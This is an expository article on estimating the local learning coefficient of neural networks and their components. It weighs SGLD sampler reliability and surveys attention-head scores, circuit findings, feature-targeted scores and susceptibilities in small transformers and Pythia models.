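For a whole component whose loss doesn't curve downwards, the slopes lower the estimate by at most 4.5 times the sum of their squares. Whether this matters depends on how large the slopes are relative to the score. The effect could distort comparisons between training steps, because a head's estimate might rise as its slopes shrink even if the shape of the basin stays the same. Estimates on data other than the training data have the same problem.

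Lau and colleagues also got negative estimates. They suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull, but warn that the chain may then explore too little. A strong pull is therefore partly a practical compromise for networks that haven't reached a minimum.

### Tests against known values

To check the estimates properly, we need networks whose true scores are known. The largest known examples are deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. The toy network from the earlier sections is a very small deep linear network. Lau and colleagues generated random ones with about a thousand to 100 million weights, and their estimates closely followed the theoretical values across this range. The estimates were about as accurate with weights found by training as with weights known to be optimal.

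The test used very different settings from those for attention heads. It used γ = 1 and up to a million data points, at which *n*β is about 72,000. The chains ran for 10,000 to 50,000 steps, and only the last tenth was kept. By the one-weight formula, a direction then counts for half of its true score at a steepness of about 0.000007, compared with 3.3 for the attention heads. Even 50,000 steps would be too few for the chain to settle in such a shallow direction, but these settings are still much closer to the limit in the definition. The test shows that the method can work, but not that it works with the attention-head settings of *n*β = 30, γ = 200 and 200 draws.

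Hitchcock and Hoogland point out another weakness in this test. A deep linear network has many optimal weight settings, whose LLCs can differ. Lau and colleagues compared each estimate with the lowest of these LLCs, which is only a lower bound on the LLC at the setting they had sampled. Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark in which they know the exact LLC at each chosen setting. It includes highly degenerate settings in networks of up to 100 million weights and more typical ones in networks of up to about 10,000.

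All five samplers tested on this benchmark could reach an average error near zero at some step size, but many of the plain SGLD runs at those step sizes diverged. Two samplers that adapt the step size for each weight were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ordered pairs of networks correctly more often. Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical settings of the weights but consistently too low at highly degenerate ones. Within one network design, this error would tend to exaggerate the difference between a simple and a complex setting without reversing their order.

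Hitchcock and Hoogland also estimated the scores of single attention heads during the training of a four-layer transformer. The true values are unknown, so they could check only whether the estimates were stable. One of the adaptive samplers, based on RMSProp, gave consistent curves, while plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp sampler returned no number, but plain SGLD could return a plausible wrong value with no sign of failure. This is the most direct evidence about the estimates for components, and it counts against plain SGLD, the sampler that Wang and colleagues used. It doesn't show that their curves are wrong, since they studied a smaller network and chose their own step size.

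There is also no general proof that these samplers work. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the usual convergence guarantees rely on assumptions about how fast the gradient grows, and that deep linear networks with more than one layer violate them. They treat why the samplers succeed near a trained setting as an open theoretical problem.

### Modular addition

Nonlinear networks trained on modular addition provide a test of the estimates. The task is to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a prime *p*. A network can memorize the roughly *p*² answers or learn a general method. In theory, the LLC should grow in proportion to *p* for the general method and to *p*² for memorization.

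SGLD estimates largely match these predictions. In one set of experiments, the estimates for networks that had learned the general method were close to linear in *p* and within a factor of two of the theoretical values. For networks trained on a random table, which they could only memorize, the estimates grew roughly as *p*² as long as the table was small enough to learn well.

The same experiments also tested redundancy. At the largest prime, different training runs produced networks with four to seven separate circuits for the same task, but the networks' estimates stayed within about 10% of each other. This resembles the duplicated heads in the previous section, where extra copies don't raise the joint score.

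*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) derives exact formulas for the LLC of a simpler design. The network has *K* hidden neurons that square their inputs, each with 2*p* incoming weights and *p* outgoing ones. As in the toy network, each neuron has one free direction among its 3*p* weights. For a typical solution in a network that isn't too wide, the LLC is therefore *K*(3*p* − 1)/2. Under the same conditions, the score of one neuron with the others frozen is (3*p* − 1)/2, so here the neurons' scores add up to the score of the whole network.

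Cullen and colleagues found that the estimated LLC tracked the change from memorizing to generalizing during training, even though they computed it only from the training data. Like the other tests on modular addition, this one scored whole networks.

### Compressibility of language models

The true LLC of a large language model is unknown, so Urdshals and colleagues compared the estimates with an independent measure, how compressible the model is. They studied models of up to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many points in training. They rounded every weight in a model to one of a fixed number of evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. A model that needs fewer values is more compressible.

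An informal version of their theory predicts that models with a higher LLC (λ) need a finer grid when their weights are rounded. Rounding moves the weights to a nearby point on the grid, and the loss stays low if the grid's cells are small enough to fit inside the low-loss region. For a model with *d* weights and a small tolerance *t*, each weight needs roughly (λ/*d*) · log₂(1/*t*) bits.

The estimates agreed with this prediction. Over a large range of training, the required number of values rose with the estimated LLC, and a straight line accounted for 98% of the variation (R² = 0.98). The fits left out some of the saved copies. Models with higher estimates also tended to be less compressible by tensor factorization, which replaces large weight matrices with products of smaller ones, but this relation was weaker.

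This is good evidence that the estimates capture something real about large models, but it has two limits. Within each model, both quantities rose as training went on, and any two quantities that rise steadily will be strongly correlated. Rounding also resembles the estimator, since both involve moving the weights by a small but finite amount and checking the loss. The match therefore supports treating the estimate as a measure of how well the network tolerates small changes to its weights. It is weaker evidence about the exact exponent in the definition, and Urdshals and colleagues expect the estimates to differ from the true values.

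They also used an adaptive sampler and scored only whole models. A similar test for components would round the weights of one attention head at a time and compare how much rounding each head tolerates with its estimated score.

### A toy network with no transition

A May 2026 test gives a reason to be careful about changes in the estimate during training. It used a small network that must pass several input features through two neurons. In the textbook case, training plateaus, then jumps to a better arrangement that makes full use of both dimensions. Some researchers had hoped to detect such transitions with the LLC.

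Of 20 runs with different random starting points, only about a quarter had a clean plateau and jump. In those runs, the estimated LLC was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points of the same run. The experimenter then varied the sparsity of the features. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network kept two features and no transition occurred, but the estimate drifted about three times as much during training as at the usual sparsity of 0.7. A large change in the estimate is therefore not enough to show that a circuit has formed.

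The test didn't compare the estimates with known values, so the result doesn't show that they were inaccurate. The drift might reflect a real change in the LLC that is unrelated to circuits. Part of it could also come from keeping the settings the same. If sparsity means the probability that a feature is zero, features are active 70% of the time at a sparsity of 0.3 and 30% at 0.7. More active features tend to make the loss steeper, and with the same settings, the one-weight formula gives higher estimates for steeper basins.

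The test scored the whole network, so it doesn't bear directly on whether a head with a higher score than its neighbor is more complex. It matters more for curves that follow one head's score through training. A bend in such a curve could come from a new circuit, a change in steepness or a shrinking slope. Other evidence is needed to tell which, such as switching the head off and seeing which predictions get worse.

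## What the scores showed on attention heads

Wang and colleagues estimated the weight-refined LLC of every attention head in a small language model at many points during training. They also used other methods to work out what each head does, so they could check whether heads with different functions have different scores.

### The network

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already trained the network and studied it as a whole in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. The network is a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP blocks. It has about 3 million weights, a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens and a residual stream of 256 numbers per position. Training ran for about 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text that includes web pages, scientific papers and computer code.

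Hoogland and colleagues tracked the estimated LLC of the whole network and divided training into five stages at the turning points of the curve:

| Stage | Last step | What the network learns | Change in the estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | Common pairs of tokens | +26.4 |
| 2 | 6,500 | Longer common sequences | +22.5 |
| 3 | 8,500 | Attending to the previous token | −1.6 |
| 4 | 17,000 | Induction | +8.6 |
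| 5 | 50,000 | Smaller refinements | +1.8 |

If each head has the usual width, an eighth of the residual stream's, it has about 33,000 weights, and its exact score could be as high as 16,000. At the end of training, most estimates lie between 20 and 50. With the settings described in the previous section, shallow directions add almost nothing to an estimate, so these numbers are useful only for comparing heads with each other.

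### Sorting the heads without the score

Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so 1:6 is head 6 in layer 1, the second of the two layers. Some heads are easy to recognize from their attention. A previous-token head attends almost entirely to the token before the current one, and a current-token head attends to the current token. Induction heads continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text. Hoogland and colleagues had identified the previous-token and induction heads with standard tests before anyone scored individual heads.

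Wang and colleagues call the remaining heads multigram heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, usually three or four, which may have gaps, such as "prevent … from". They used a four-step procedure to find out which patterns each head helps to predict:

1. Replace the head's output with its average over the dataset, which is called mean ablation.
2. Search 100,000 text samples for the 1,000 tokens whose loss rises most.
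3. Check automatically whether each of these tokens completes an induction pattern, a pair of brackets, a sequence with gaps or a sequence without gaps, in that order.
4. Label the head by the type of pattern that explains the most tokens, and read through examples by hand.

"Brackets" here include quotation marks and paired words such as "neither … nor". The procedure gave the following types:

| Type | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
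|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | none |
| Current-token | 0:5 | none |
| Induction | none | 1:6, 1:7 |
| Multigram, specialized in brackets | 0:7 | 1:3, 1:5 |
| Other multigram | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6 | 1:0, 1:1, 1:2, 1:4 |

Some of these labels are better supported than others. Brackets explained 98% of the tokens for head 1:5 and 43% for head 1:3, but only 23% for head 0:7. Wang and colleagues classified 0:7 as a bracket head after reading its examples, many of which the automatic check had missed.

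### Heads with different jobs have different curves

The heads' score curves look similar early in training and diverge later. For each head, Wang and colleagues joined the curve on the Pile to the curve on computer code. They then gave the joined curves to clustering algorithms, which group similar curves without information about the heads' types.

The groups closely matched the head types. With three groups in layer 0, the standard k-means clustering algorithm put the two previous-token heads in one group, the current-token head in another and the five multigram heads in the third. With two groups in layer 1, it separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. With four groups, it also paired the two bracket heads.

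A random division into groups of the same sizes would match the types 1 time in 168 in layer 0 and 1 time in 28 in layer 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers chose the number of groups by looking at the plots, and the layer 0 result also depended on the algorithm. Two of the four algorithms they tried recovered the three types in that layer, while the other two put the current-token head with the previous-token heads and split up the multigram heads. In layer 1, all four algorithms put the induction heads in their own group when set to produce three groups.

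Wang and colleagues write that they could not have clustered the heads without seeing how the scores changed during training. The shape of a head's score curve depends partly on when the head learned its job. For example, the curve of head 0:0 differs from those of the other multigram heads early in training, when this head attended mainly to spaces. The clusters are therefore evidence that heads with different jobs develop differently, which could be true even if the height of a curve didn't measure complexity. They also don't show how to interpret a network's score when only the fully trained version is available.

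### Simple rules and memorized patterns

The final scores bear more directly on complexity. In layer 1, heads that follow simple rules end training with lower scores than heads that memorize many sequences. The induction rule and the rule for closing brackets each fit in one sentence, but describing head 1:4 takes a long list, because it helps predict news phrases such as "Associated Press", words that follow quotations, and expressions such as "keep … safe". Wang and colleagues don't claim the same ordering for layer 0, although attending to the previous token is also a simple rule.

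They also counted the different patterns each multigram head helps predict. The final score rises with this count, and a straight line accounts for 78% of the variation in layer 0 and 81% in layer 1. This is roughly what we would expect from the theory, because each extra sequence a head has to store can constrain its weights in a new way, whereas a rule can cover many sequences with the same constraints.

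The correlations are about 0.88 for the five multigram heads in layer 0 and 0.90 for the six in layer 1. With so few heads, one unusual head could change either correlation considerably. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0 to 0.99 in layer 0 and from 0.33 to 0.99 in layer 1.

The count is also a rough measure of how much a head has memorized. It covers only patterns that appear among the 1,000 most affected tokens, and the highest counts are around 160. The automatic check for sequences with gaps used a fixed list, which the researchers compiled partly by reading the heads' examples. They think the list probably missed quite a few of these sequences. The count also treats every pattern as equally complicated, so a pair of brackets adds as much as a four-token phrase.

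### Two induction heads on code

Code repeats variable names and bits of syntax, so induction is useful for predicting it. Wang and colleagues therefore expected the induction heads to score higher on code from GitHub than on the Pile. They expected heads that specialize in multigrams rare in code to score lower on the GitHub code than on the Pile, and both predictions were correct.

The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, have nearly the same score on the Pile at the end of training, but 1:6 scores clearly higher on code. This suggested that 1:6 specializes in the kinds of repetition found in code. To check, the researchers removed each head by mean ablation and looked at the tokens whose loss rose most. More of the examples for 1:6 than for 1:7 involved punctuation and special characters.

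This check supports the idea that 1:6 is specialized, but it doesn't show that 1:6 has a more complicated job on code. An induction head follows the same rule on both kinds of data. If code contains more of the patterns that 1:6 predicts, changes to the head's weights will raise the loss more steeply, which raises the estimate without changing the exact score. The network is also unlikely to be at a minimum of the loss on code, which can distort the estimates further. Wang and colleagues informally attribute the difference to how important the heads are for predicting code.

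### Scoring two heads together

The code curves also suggested that induction head 1:7 formed several thousand steps before induction head 1:6. Wang and colleagues confirmed this order with a measure of in-context learning, which is how much better the network predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. With 1:7 removed, in-context learning improved at about the step where the code curve of 1:6 peaked, and with 1:6 removed, it improved at about the step where the curve of 1:7 peaked.

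They then let the weights of both heads vary at once and estimated a joint score for the pair. On code, this score peaked when the main improvement in the intact network's in-context learning ended. The peak therefore marked when the pair as a whole was in place, although the two heads had formed at different times.

This shows that the method can score a set of heads that a researcher has chosen because they do the same job. The researchers used the joint score only for timing, though, and didn't compare it with the sum of the heads' separate scores, so we don't know the interaction term for the pair. It should be negative if the two heads partly duplicate each other.

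### A circuit for nested brackets

The most elaborate use of the scores led to a circuit that nobody had described before. A two-layer transformer behaves much like a one-layer transformer early in training but begins to differ around stage 3. Because no head in a one-layer transformer can use another head's output, Wang and colleagues suspected that the two-layer network was starting to coordinate heads across layers to predict more complicated multigrams, and that this was displacing simpler ones.

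They looked for the displaced patterns by scoring the heads on a one-layer transformer's predictions instead of the training data. Each score was meant to reflect what the head contributes to the simple patterns such a network can learn.

Early in training, these scores were close to the scores on the Pile, but around stage 3 they began to fall relative to the Pile scores. The drop was large for the previous-token, current-token and induction heads, which was easy to explain because these heads had helped to predict simple multigrams before they took on other functions. It was also large for the multigram heads in layer 0, which was surprising because ablation suggested that these heads kept predicting multigrams throughout training. The drop was much smaller for the multigram heads in layer 1.

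Wang and colleagues proposed that the layer-0 multigram heads had begun to forget some of their simple patterns and pass information to the multigram heads in layer 1. The drop in scores alone is weak evidence for this. As the two-layer network improves, its predictions should move away from those of the one-layer network, so it won't be at a minimum of the new loss, and the resulting slopes can lower the estimates whether or not a head has forgotten anything. These slopes don't explain the difference between the layers as easily, but the evidence for the circuit comes mainly from other experiments.

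One experiment compared the tokens that each head affected at step 8,500 and at the end of training. At step 8,500, head 0:7 helped to predict the later parts of words such as "transient" and "Fitzgerald". By the end, removing it mainly affected brackets, much like removing head 1:5. Head 0:0 at first helped to predict "ago" in phrases like "years ago", but a head in the next layer, 1:0, later took over this role.

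A more direct test used artificial sentences with parentheses. Removing head 1:5 sharply raised the loss on the closing bracket. To find out whether 1:5 depended on the layer-0 multigram heads, the researchers used path patching, which changes the information that travels along one route through a network:

1. Run the network with the layer-0 multigram heads mean-ablated, and record the output of 1:5.
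2. Run the intact network on the same text, but replace the output of 1:5 with the recording.
3. Compare the loss on the closing bracket with the loss in the intact network.

Any increase in loss must come through head 1:5, because everything else before the final output is intact. For nested brackets, such as a quotation inside parentheses, the loss rose at the point in training when the researchers had expected the layer-0 heads to change roles. For brackets without nesting, the same procedure made predictions worse during stage 4 but had little effect by the end of training. This makes sense because closing a single bracket requires less information about which brackets have already been opened and closed.

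The weights also supported the idea that the layer-0 and layer-1 multigram heads cooperate. K-composition estimates how much a later head's choice of where to attend depends on the residual stream directions that an earlier head writes to. During stage 4, the K-composition values between the layer-0 and layer-1 multigram heads rose together, while those between the layer-0 multigram heads and the induction heads fell. But most of the values for the multigram heads were below 0.1, and two unrelated random matrices of this size would typically give about 0.06. The shared rise is therefore more informative than the values themselves, and path patching is the strongest evidence that the heads cooperate.

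Because the network isn't modular, the score of head 0:7 in this circuit includes constraints from other heads that use its output. When 1:5 is frozen, for example, changing 0:7 can spoil the information that 1:5 uses and so raise the loss. Scoring the whole circuit would require letting all its heads vary together, and Wang and colleagues didn't report such a score.

### Complexity or importance?

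The scores could reflect a head's importance rather than the complexity of its job. A head that predicts many patterns probably also affects the loss on many tokens, so disturbing it does more damage. Importance alone could produce the correlation between the scores and the number of memorized patterns. One ablation measure, which replaces a head's output with its output on a different text, ranked the heads at the end of training in almost exactly the same order as the scores did.

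The size of the disturbance makes this concern more serious. A score of 30 means that the random changes raised the loss by an average of 1 per token, while setting the output of a layer-1 head to zero raised it by only about 0.2 or less. The random changes therefore did more harm than removing the head, presumably because the altered head was adding noise to the residual stream. An estimate made this way depends partly on how much harm a malfunctioning head can do, which is different from how precisely the data determine its weights.

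A head's score can also leave out work done by other heads. When we score induction head 1:6, we freeze the previous-token heads it relies on, so they supply their information without adding to the score. The low score of 1:6 may therefore mean that it performs only part of a simple algorithm. The multigram heads also rely on frozen heads to some extent, as the bracket circuit shows, but we don't know whether they do so as much. Comparing joint scores for complete circuits would be fairer.

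The hand classification is a bigger problem for the multigram heads than for the previous-token and induction heads, whose labels came from earlier standard tests. For the multigram heads, the researchers wrote the pattern templates and relied on their own reading of examples. The same researcher led the classification and ran the cluster analysis. Having someone without access to the scores repeat the labeling would show how much the results depend on these judgments.

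The experiment gives moderate evidence that, within one layer of this network, heads with higher scores tend to have jobs that take longer to describe, but much weaker evidence that complexity is the reason. To separate complexity from importance, one could train several small networks in which a head has to store a known number of sequences, and adjust how often each sequence appears so that removing the head always hurts performance by the same amount. If the score still rose with the number of sequences, importance couldn't explain the increase.

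### Other training runs

Wang and colleagues trained three more networks with the same design from different random starting points. All four networks developed a current-token head, along with previous-token and induction heads. The original and one of the new networks had two previous-token heads and two induction heads, and the other two networks had one of each. Some runs had no stage 3, in which the whole network's LLC falls, but the scores of the multigram heads always began to fall after stage 2.

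The researchers then applied the groups they had found in the original network to the new curves. This is a better test than the original clustering because they had fixed the groups in advance. In layer 1, the division into two groups correctly separated the induction heads in all three new networks. The chance of getting all three right by picking the same number of heads at random each time is 1 in 1,792. The division of layer 0 into three groups was correct in one network, misplaced one head in another, and failed to separate the current-token head from four multigram heads in the third.

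The difference between induction heads and other heads therefore appears reliable for this design. The correlation with memorized patterns is the result most directly relevant to complexity, but the researchers reported it only for the original network.

### Larger models

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated that correlation on a larger model. But Wang and colleagues repeated part of the code analysis on Pythia-70m, which has MLP blocks and about 70 million weights. They compared each head's score on code with its score on the Pile. The difference picked out the model's only previous-token head and a group of heads in a later layer that matched its induction heads, with one exception. This extends the specialization result to a larger model, but it doesn't test whether heads with more complicated jobs score higher. Other work has moved to related measures,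 such as the susceptibilities of attention heads in *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026).

The closest test on a much larger model is by Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied how Pythia-1B, which has 128 attention heads and 16 MLP blocks, predicts the correct closing bracket. They first identified a circuit of 26 components by intervening on the network's activity, without using any scores. They then scored all 144 components and compared the scores with the effect of setting each component's output to zero.

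At the end of training, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on natural text containing brackets, for which Ji and colleagues hadn't identified the circuit. They compared the scores with the effects of removing components, so the test measures how well the scores track importance, but not whether high-scoring components have more complicated functions.

They also found that SGLD with standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so they used other methods that kept the weight changes small enough to preserve the predictions. This finding is consistent with the large increases in loss on which the smaller network's estimates were based, but it doesn't prove that those estimates suffered from the same problem.

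Another result from Ji and colleagues suggests that a component can become more important without becoming much more complex. They calculated a version of the score that comes closer to counting the directions in a component's weights that the data constrain. Changes in this count during training had a correlation of 0.47 with changes in the effect of removing the component for components outside the bracket circuit, but only 0.09 for those in the circuit. As the components in the circuit became more important, their effects grew mostly along directions that the data already constrained, so the count barely changed. A more faithful estimate of the LLC might therefore depend less on importance than the estimates for the small network did.

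Ji and colleagues also scored the eight heads in layer 0 together, and the joint score was 5.8% lower than the sum of the separate scores. Removing all eight at once did far more damage than the separate removals would suggest, so these heads can partly compensate for one another. We would expect the joint score of such a group to be lower than the sum. Estimates based on small changes to the weights tend to add up even when heads overlap, so the small gap doesn't show that the heads are nearly independent.

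## Scoring a function instead of a set of weights

The weight-refined LLC requires choosing a set of weights to measure, and that choice may not match how the network's computation is divided among its weights. Other measures start from a function the network computes and don't require specifying which weights contribute to it.

### The feature-targeted LLC

A feature is a number that we can read off a network's internal activity on a given text, such as how far the residual stream points in a certain direction. The feature-targeted LLC lets every weight vary, but replaces the training loss with a loss that tracks one feature. Let *w*\* be the trained weights, *w* the changed weights and f(*w*, *x*) the feature's value on a text *x*. There are three versions:

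- The functional version measures how much the feature changes. Its loss is the average of [f(*w*, *x*) − f(*w*\*, *x*)]² over the texts.
- The behavioral version measures how much the change in the feature affects the network's predictions. We compute f(*w*, *x*) with the changed weights, then run the trained network on the same text while forcing the feature to take that value. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, between these predictions and the trained network's usual ones.
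- The natural version forces the feature in the same way, but its loss is the ordinary training loss minus the trained network's training loss.

The functional and behavioral losses are never negative and are zero at the trained weights, so the trained weights always minimize both. This avoids a problem that affects most estimates for attention heads. The natural version still requires the network to be at a minimum of its training loss, and nobody appears to have tested it.

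In the toy network that copies two inputs through two shared neurons, we can take the first output as the feature. This output is a weighted sum of the two inputs, so the functional loss rises only when one of the two coefficients changes, and the score is 2/2 = 1. The second output also scores 1. These scores add up to the whole network's score of 2, even though each output depends on both neurons. When we divided the weights instead, the parts' scores added up to 3 or 4.

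The scores of individual features don't always sum to their combined score either. Two features that read the same direction would each get the full score, and so would the pair.

The behavioral version also depends on how the rest of the network uses the feature. If later layers did not use a feature, its behavioral score would be 0 no matter how much computation went into producing it, while its functional score would stay the same.

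### A test on GPT-2 small

The only published test of the feature-targeted LLC appears to be an exploratory one from 2024. The researchers tested whether the score could distinguish real features from arbitrary directions in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with about 124 million weights.

The researchers used directions found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as examples of real features. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. People can often say what these directions respond to, such as a topic or a type of punctuation. The researchers scored 500 SAE features from layer 9 of the 12-layer model and compared them with 500 random directions in the same layer. For the functional version, they set a feature's value to zero whenever it was less than one standard deviation.

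They then looked for the single cutoff that best separated the two groups:

| Measure | Mean for SAE features | Mean for random directions | Misclassified at the best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 60.67 | 21.90 | 0.4% |
| Behavioral | 52.74 | 47.80 | 8.5% |
| Best ablation measure | – | – | 1% |

The best ablation measure replaced a feature with its average value and recorded the KL divergence on the 16 pieces of data where the feature was most active. It misclassified about 10 of the 1,000 directions, compared with 4 for the functional score. The functional score separated the groups well, but the researchers considered these counts too small for precise estimates, so it didn't clearly beat ablation.

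The two measures had a correlation of 0.47 across individual SAE features. This is surprising, because the functional score depends only on the weights before the feature, while the effect of ablation depends on what happens after it. The researchers suggested that some SAE features may be closer than others to the directions the model really uses, which would raise both measures. They also suggested that the model may use more of its weights to compute features that matter more for its predictions.

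The gap between the functional and behavioral results suggests that neither was close to the exact score. When a feature changes slightly, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is usually roughly proportional to the square of the change. Constant factors don't affect the exponent, so a feature that the network uses should have similar exact scores on both versions. But the random directions averaged 21.90 on one version and 47.80 on the other. The cutoff at one standard deviation may explain some of the difference. The researchers also chose the sampling settings separately for each version, by looking for estimates that settled smoothly.

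The functional version often produced exploding gradients, so they also replaced each loss L with log(1 + L), which is almost equal to L when L is small. This does not change the exact score, but it can lower an estimate if the random changes to the weights are large.

### Objections to the test

Commenters on the write-up questioned whether random directions were a fair comparison. A model's activity varies far more in some directions than in others, and a random direction may not resemble anything the model produces. The commenters suggested using sums of SAE features instead, or directions towards the model's activity on other texts.

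The uneven activity could also affect the scores directly. The researchers gave every direction the same length, but this doesn't give every feature the same spread of values. If a feature's values vary more, the same relative change produces a larger squared error, which makes the basin steeper and raises the estimate. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation before scoring would remove this effect.

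Another objection was that theory doesn't clearly predict which group should score higher. A random direction mixes many features, so damage to any of their circuits would change it, which suggests that random directions should be more complex. The researchers replied that they hadn't been sure what to expect. They offered an alternative explanation, in which correlated features have a background influence on every direction and a real feature also has its own circuit. The results fit this explanation better, but they are weak evidence for it because the researchers had no firm prediction beforehand.

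The same critic doubted that the samplers were reliable and asked whether the researchers had tried a small network where the right answer could be worked out on paper. The critic also suggested that counting the directions in which the loss has no curvature might work just as well. The researchers accepted that the numerical method had limits, but they had mainly wanted to learn whether the numbers were informative enough to be useful. They planned to study simpler networks and make the comparison with curvature. As of early December 2026, they don't appear to have published either.

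The test therefore shows that the score can pick out SAE features in one layer of one model. Nobody has yet shown that a feature with a score of 60 takes more computation to produce than a feature with a score of 40.

### Susceptibilities

A second approach uses data to specify the function. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea from physics, where researchers learn about a material by applying a weak magnetic field and measuring how strongly it responds. For a neural network, the "field" is a small change in the data, and the response is the resulting change in how much the loss rises, on average, when a component's weights vary at random.

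Suppose we mix a small fraction *h* of new data *q*′ into the training data *q*. Let ΔL be the loss on the new data minus the loss on the training data, and let φ be the extra training loss caused by changing the component's weights. Angle brackets stand for an average over sampled weight settings. The susceptibility is

χ = (1/*n*β) · (rate of change of ⟨φ⟩ with *h*, at *h* = 0).

We don't have to sample from the mixture to compute this. The samples favor settings with low loss, so mixing in the new data multiplies the probability of each setting by e^(−*n*β*h*ΔL). For small *h*, this factor is about 1 − *n*β*h*ΔL. The probabilities must still add up to 1, which changes the factor to 1 − *n*β*h*(ΔL − ⟨ΔL⟩). If we average φ with these new probabilities, ⟨φ⟩ changes by −*n*β*h* · [⟨φ ΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩]. Dividing by *h* and by *n*β gives

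χ = −[⟨φ ΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩],

which is minus the covariance of φ and ΔL. One set of samples at the original data is enough to predict the response to any small change in the data.

### A rate of change of the score

Baker and colleagues describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of a component's refined LLC as the data shift. The connection comes from the estimator, which multiplies the average extra loss by *n*β. But two things happen when the data shift: some weight settings become more likely, and each setting's loss changes. The susceptibility includes only the first effect. If *v*\* again stands for the component's trained weights, the full rate of change of the estimated score is

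*n*β · ⟨ΔL(*v*) − ΔL(*v*\*)⟩ + (*n*β)² · χ.

The two terms can have opposite signs. For example, a component with one weight might have a loss of *v*² on the training data and 2*v*² on the new data. With the settings Baker and colleagues used, *n*β = 30 and a pull of γ = 300, the first term is about +0.083 and the second about −0.014, so the estimated score rises even though the susceptibility is negative. The susceptibility is negative because the new data constrain the weight more tightly, which reduces the average extra loss on the old data. In a very steep basin the two terms nearly cancel, because the exact score is 1/2 on both kinds of data.

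A negative susceptibility therefore doesn't mean that the component becomes simpler. The size of the susceptibility is also hard to interpret on its own, because it depends on how different the new data are. Baker and colleagues warn against comparing sizes across different changes in the data.

### Sixteen responses to each token

The most detailed version of the method uses a single prediction as the new data, such as a closing bracket after a particular sentence, and gives each head a susceptibility for that prediction. When the value is negative relative to the head's average, changes to the head that make the token less likely also tend to raise the overall loss. Baker and colleagues interpret such a value as a sign that the head helps predict the token, and a positive value as a sign that it hinders the prediction.

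They applied this method to the two-layer transformer from the previous section, which has 16 attention heads. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of a range of datasets, including computer code, legal opinions and emails, and made a table for each layer with one row per token and one column per head. They call such a table a response matrix. Principal component analysis then looked for the patterns across heads that account for most of the variation between tokens:

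| Principal component | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | All heads respond alike |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | The induction circuit against the other heads |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets, less clearly |

The heads in a layer therefore respond almost identically to most tokens. If the first component is exactly uniform, its share of the variation corresponds to an average correlation between heads of about 0.95 in layer 0 and 0.99 in layer 1. The differences between heads are all in the remaining 4.7% in layer 0 and 0.9% in layer 1.

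Those small remainders still contain real structure. The second component gives positive values to the two previous-token heads, the current-token head and the two induction heads, and negative values to the other 11. If the signs were random, a match this good in both layers would occur about once in 16,000 tries. The induction circuit also appeared in the second component in all three other networks the researchers trained from different starting points. The three bracket heads appear in the third component, but so do two other heads.

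Baker and colleagues link the uniform component to splitting text into words. Word endings, repeated phrases and closing brackets have high values on it, while spaces and the beginnings of words have low ones. On their interpretation, nearly all heads work against predicting word endings, which seems odd because these are usually easy to predict.

Part of this uniform response may come from how they calculated the estimates. For the covariance formula, they took the average ⟨φ⟩ from samples that varied only the head's weights, but the average ⟨ΔL⟩ from samples that varied all the network's weights. For a given token, this second average is the same for every head, so it adds the same pattern to every column of the table. Tokens that the network normally predicts with confidence, such as word endings and repeated phrases, should get high values, because disturbing the whole network should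 harm those predictions most. Recalculating the table with head-only samples for both averages would show how much of the 95% or 99% remains.

The researchers also checked whether susceptibility measures the same thing as ablation. For the heads and datasets they examined, a token's susceptibility had almost no correlation with how much its loss changed when they removed the head. By contrast, the refined LLC ranked whole heads in nearly the same order as one ablation measure did. Noisy estimates could also produce a low correlation, but these estimates passed a consistency check. The average susceptibility over a dataset's tokens should be ten times the separately estimated value for the dataset, because that estimate used a 10% mixture. The measured slope was 9.8, with a correlation of 0.96.

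### Functions that belong to no single head

The method can also find functions that a head-by-head analysis might miss. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same network through training, this time with the heads of both layers in one table. The first component accounted for 98.81% of the variation at step 900 and 95.19% at the end, so the remaining share, which distinguishes the heads, grew about fourfold. As the induction circuit formed, repeated phrases separated from other tokens.

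They also noticed that spaces following long runs of spaces formed a separate group, which they named the "spacing fin". The network seems to count spaces, which is useful for code and formatted text. No small set of heads obviously does this counting, and the researchers don't yet know how it works. A search that began with individual heads could easily have missed it.

*Towards Spectroscopy* applies the approach to Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights. The researchers calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context. They removed the uniform component, so the possible problem with it shouldn't affect their results much. They found 510 clusters, each a group of tokens that were close to each other but far from the rest.

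Many clusters group tokens by function instead of spelling. The asterisk appears in one cluster when it means multiplication and in another when it marks italic text. The words "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject. The researchers read a random sample of 30 clusters and judged that a single theme described more than 90% of the examples in most of them.

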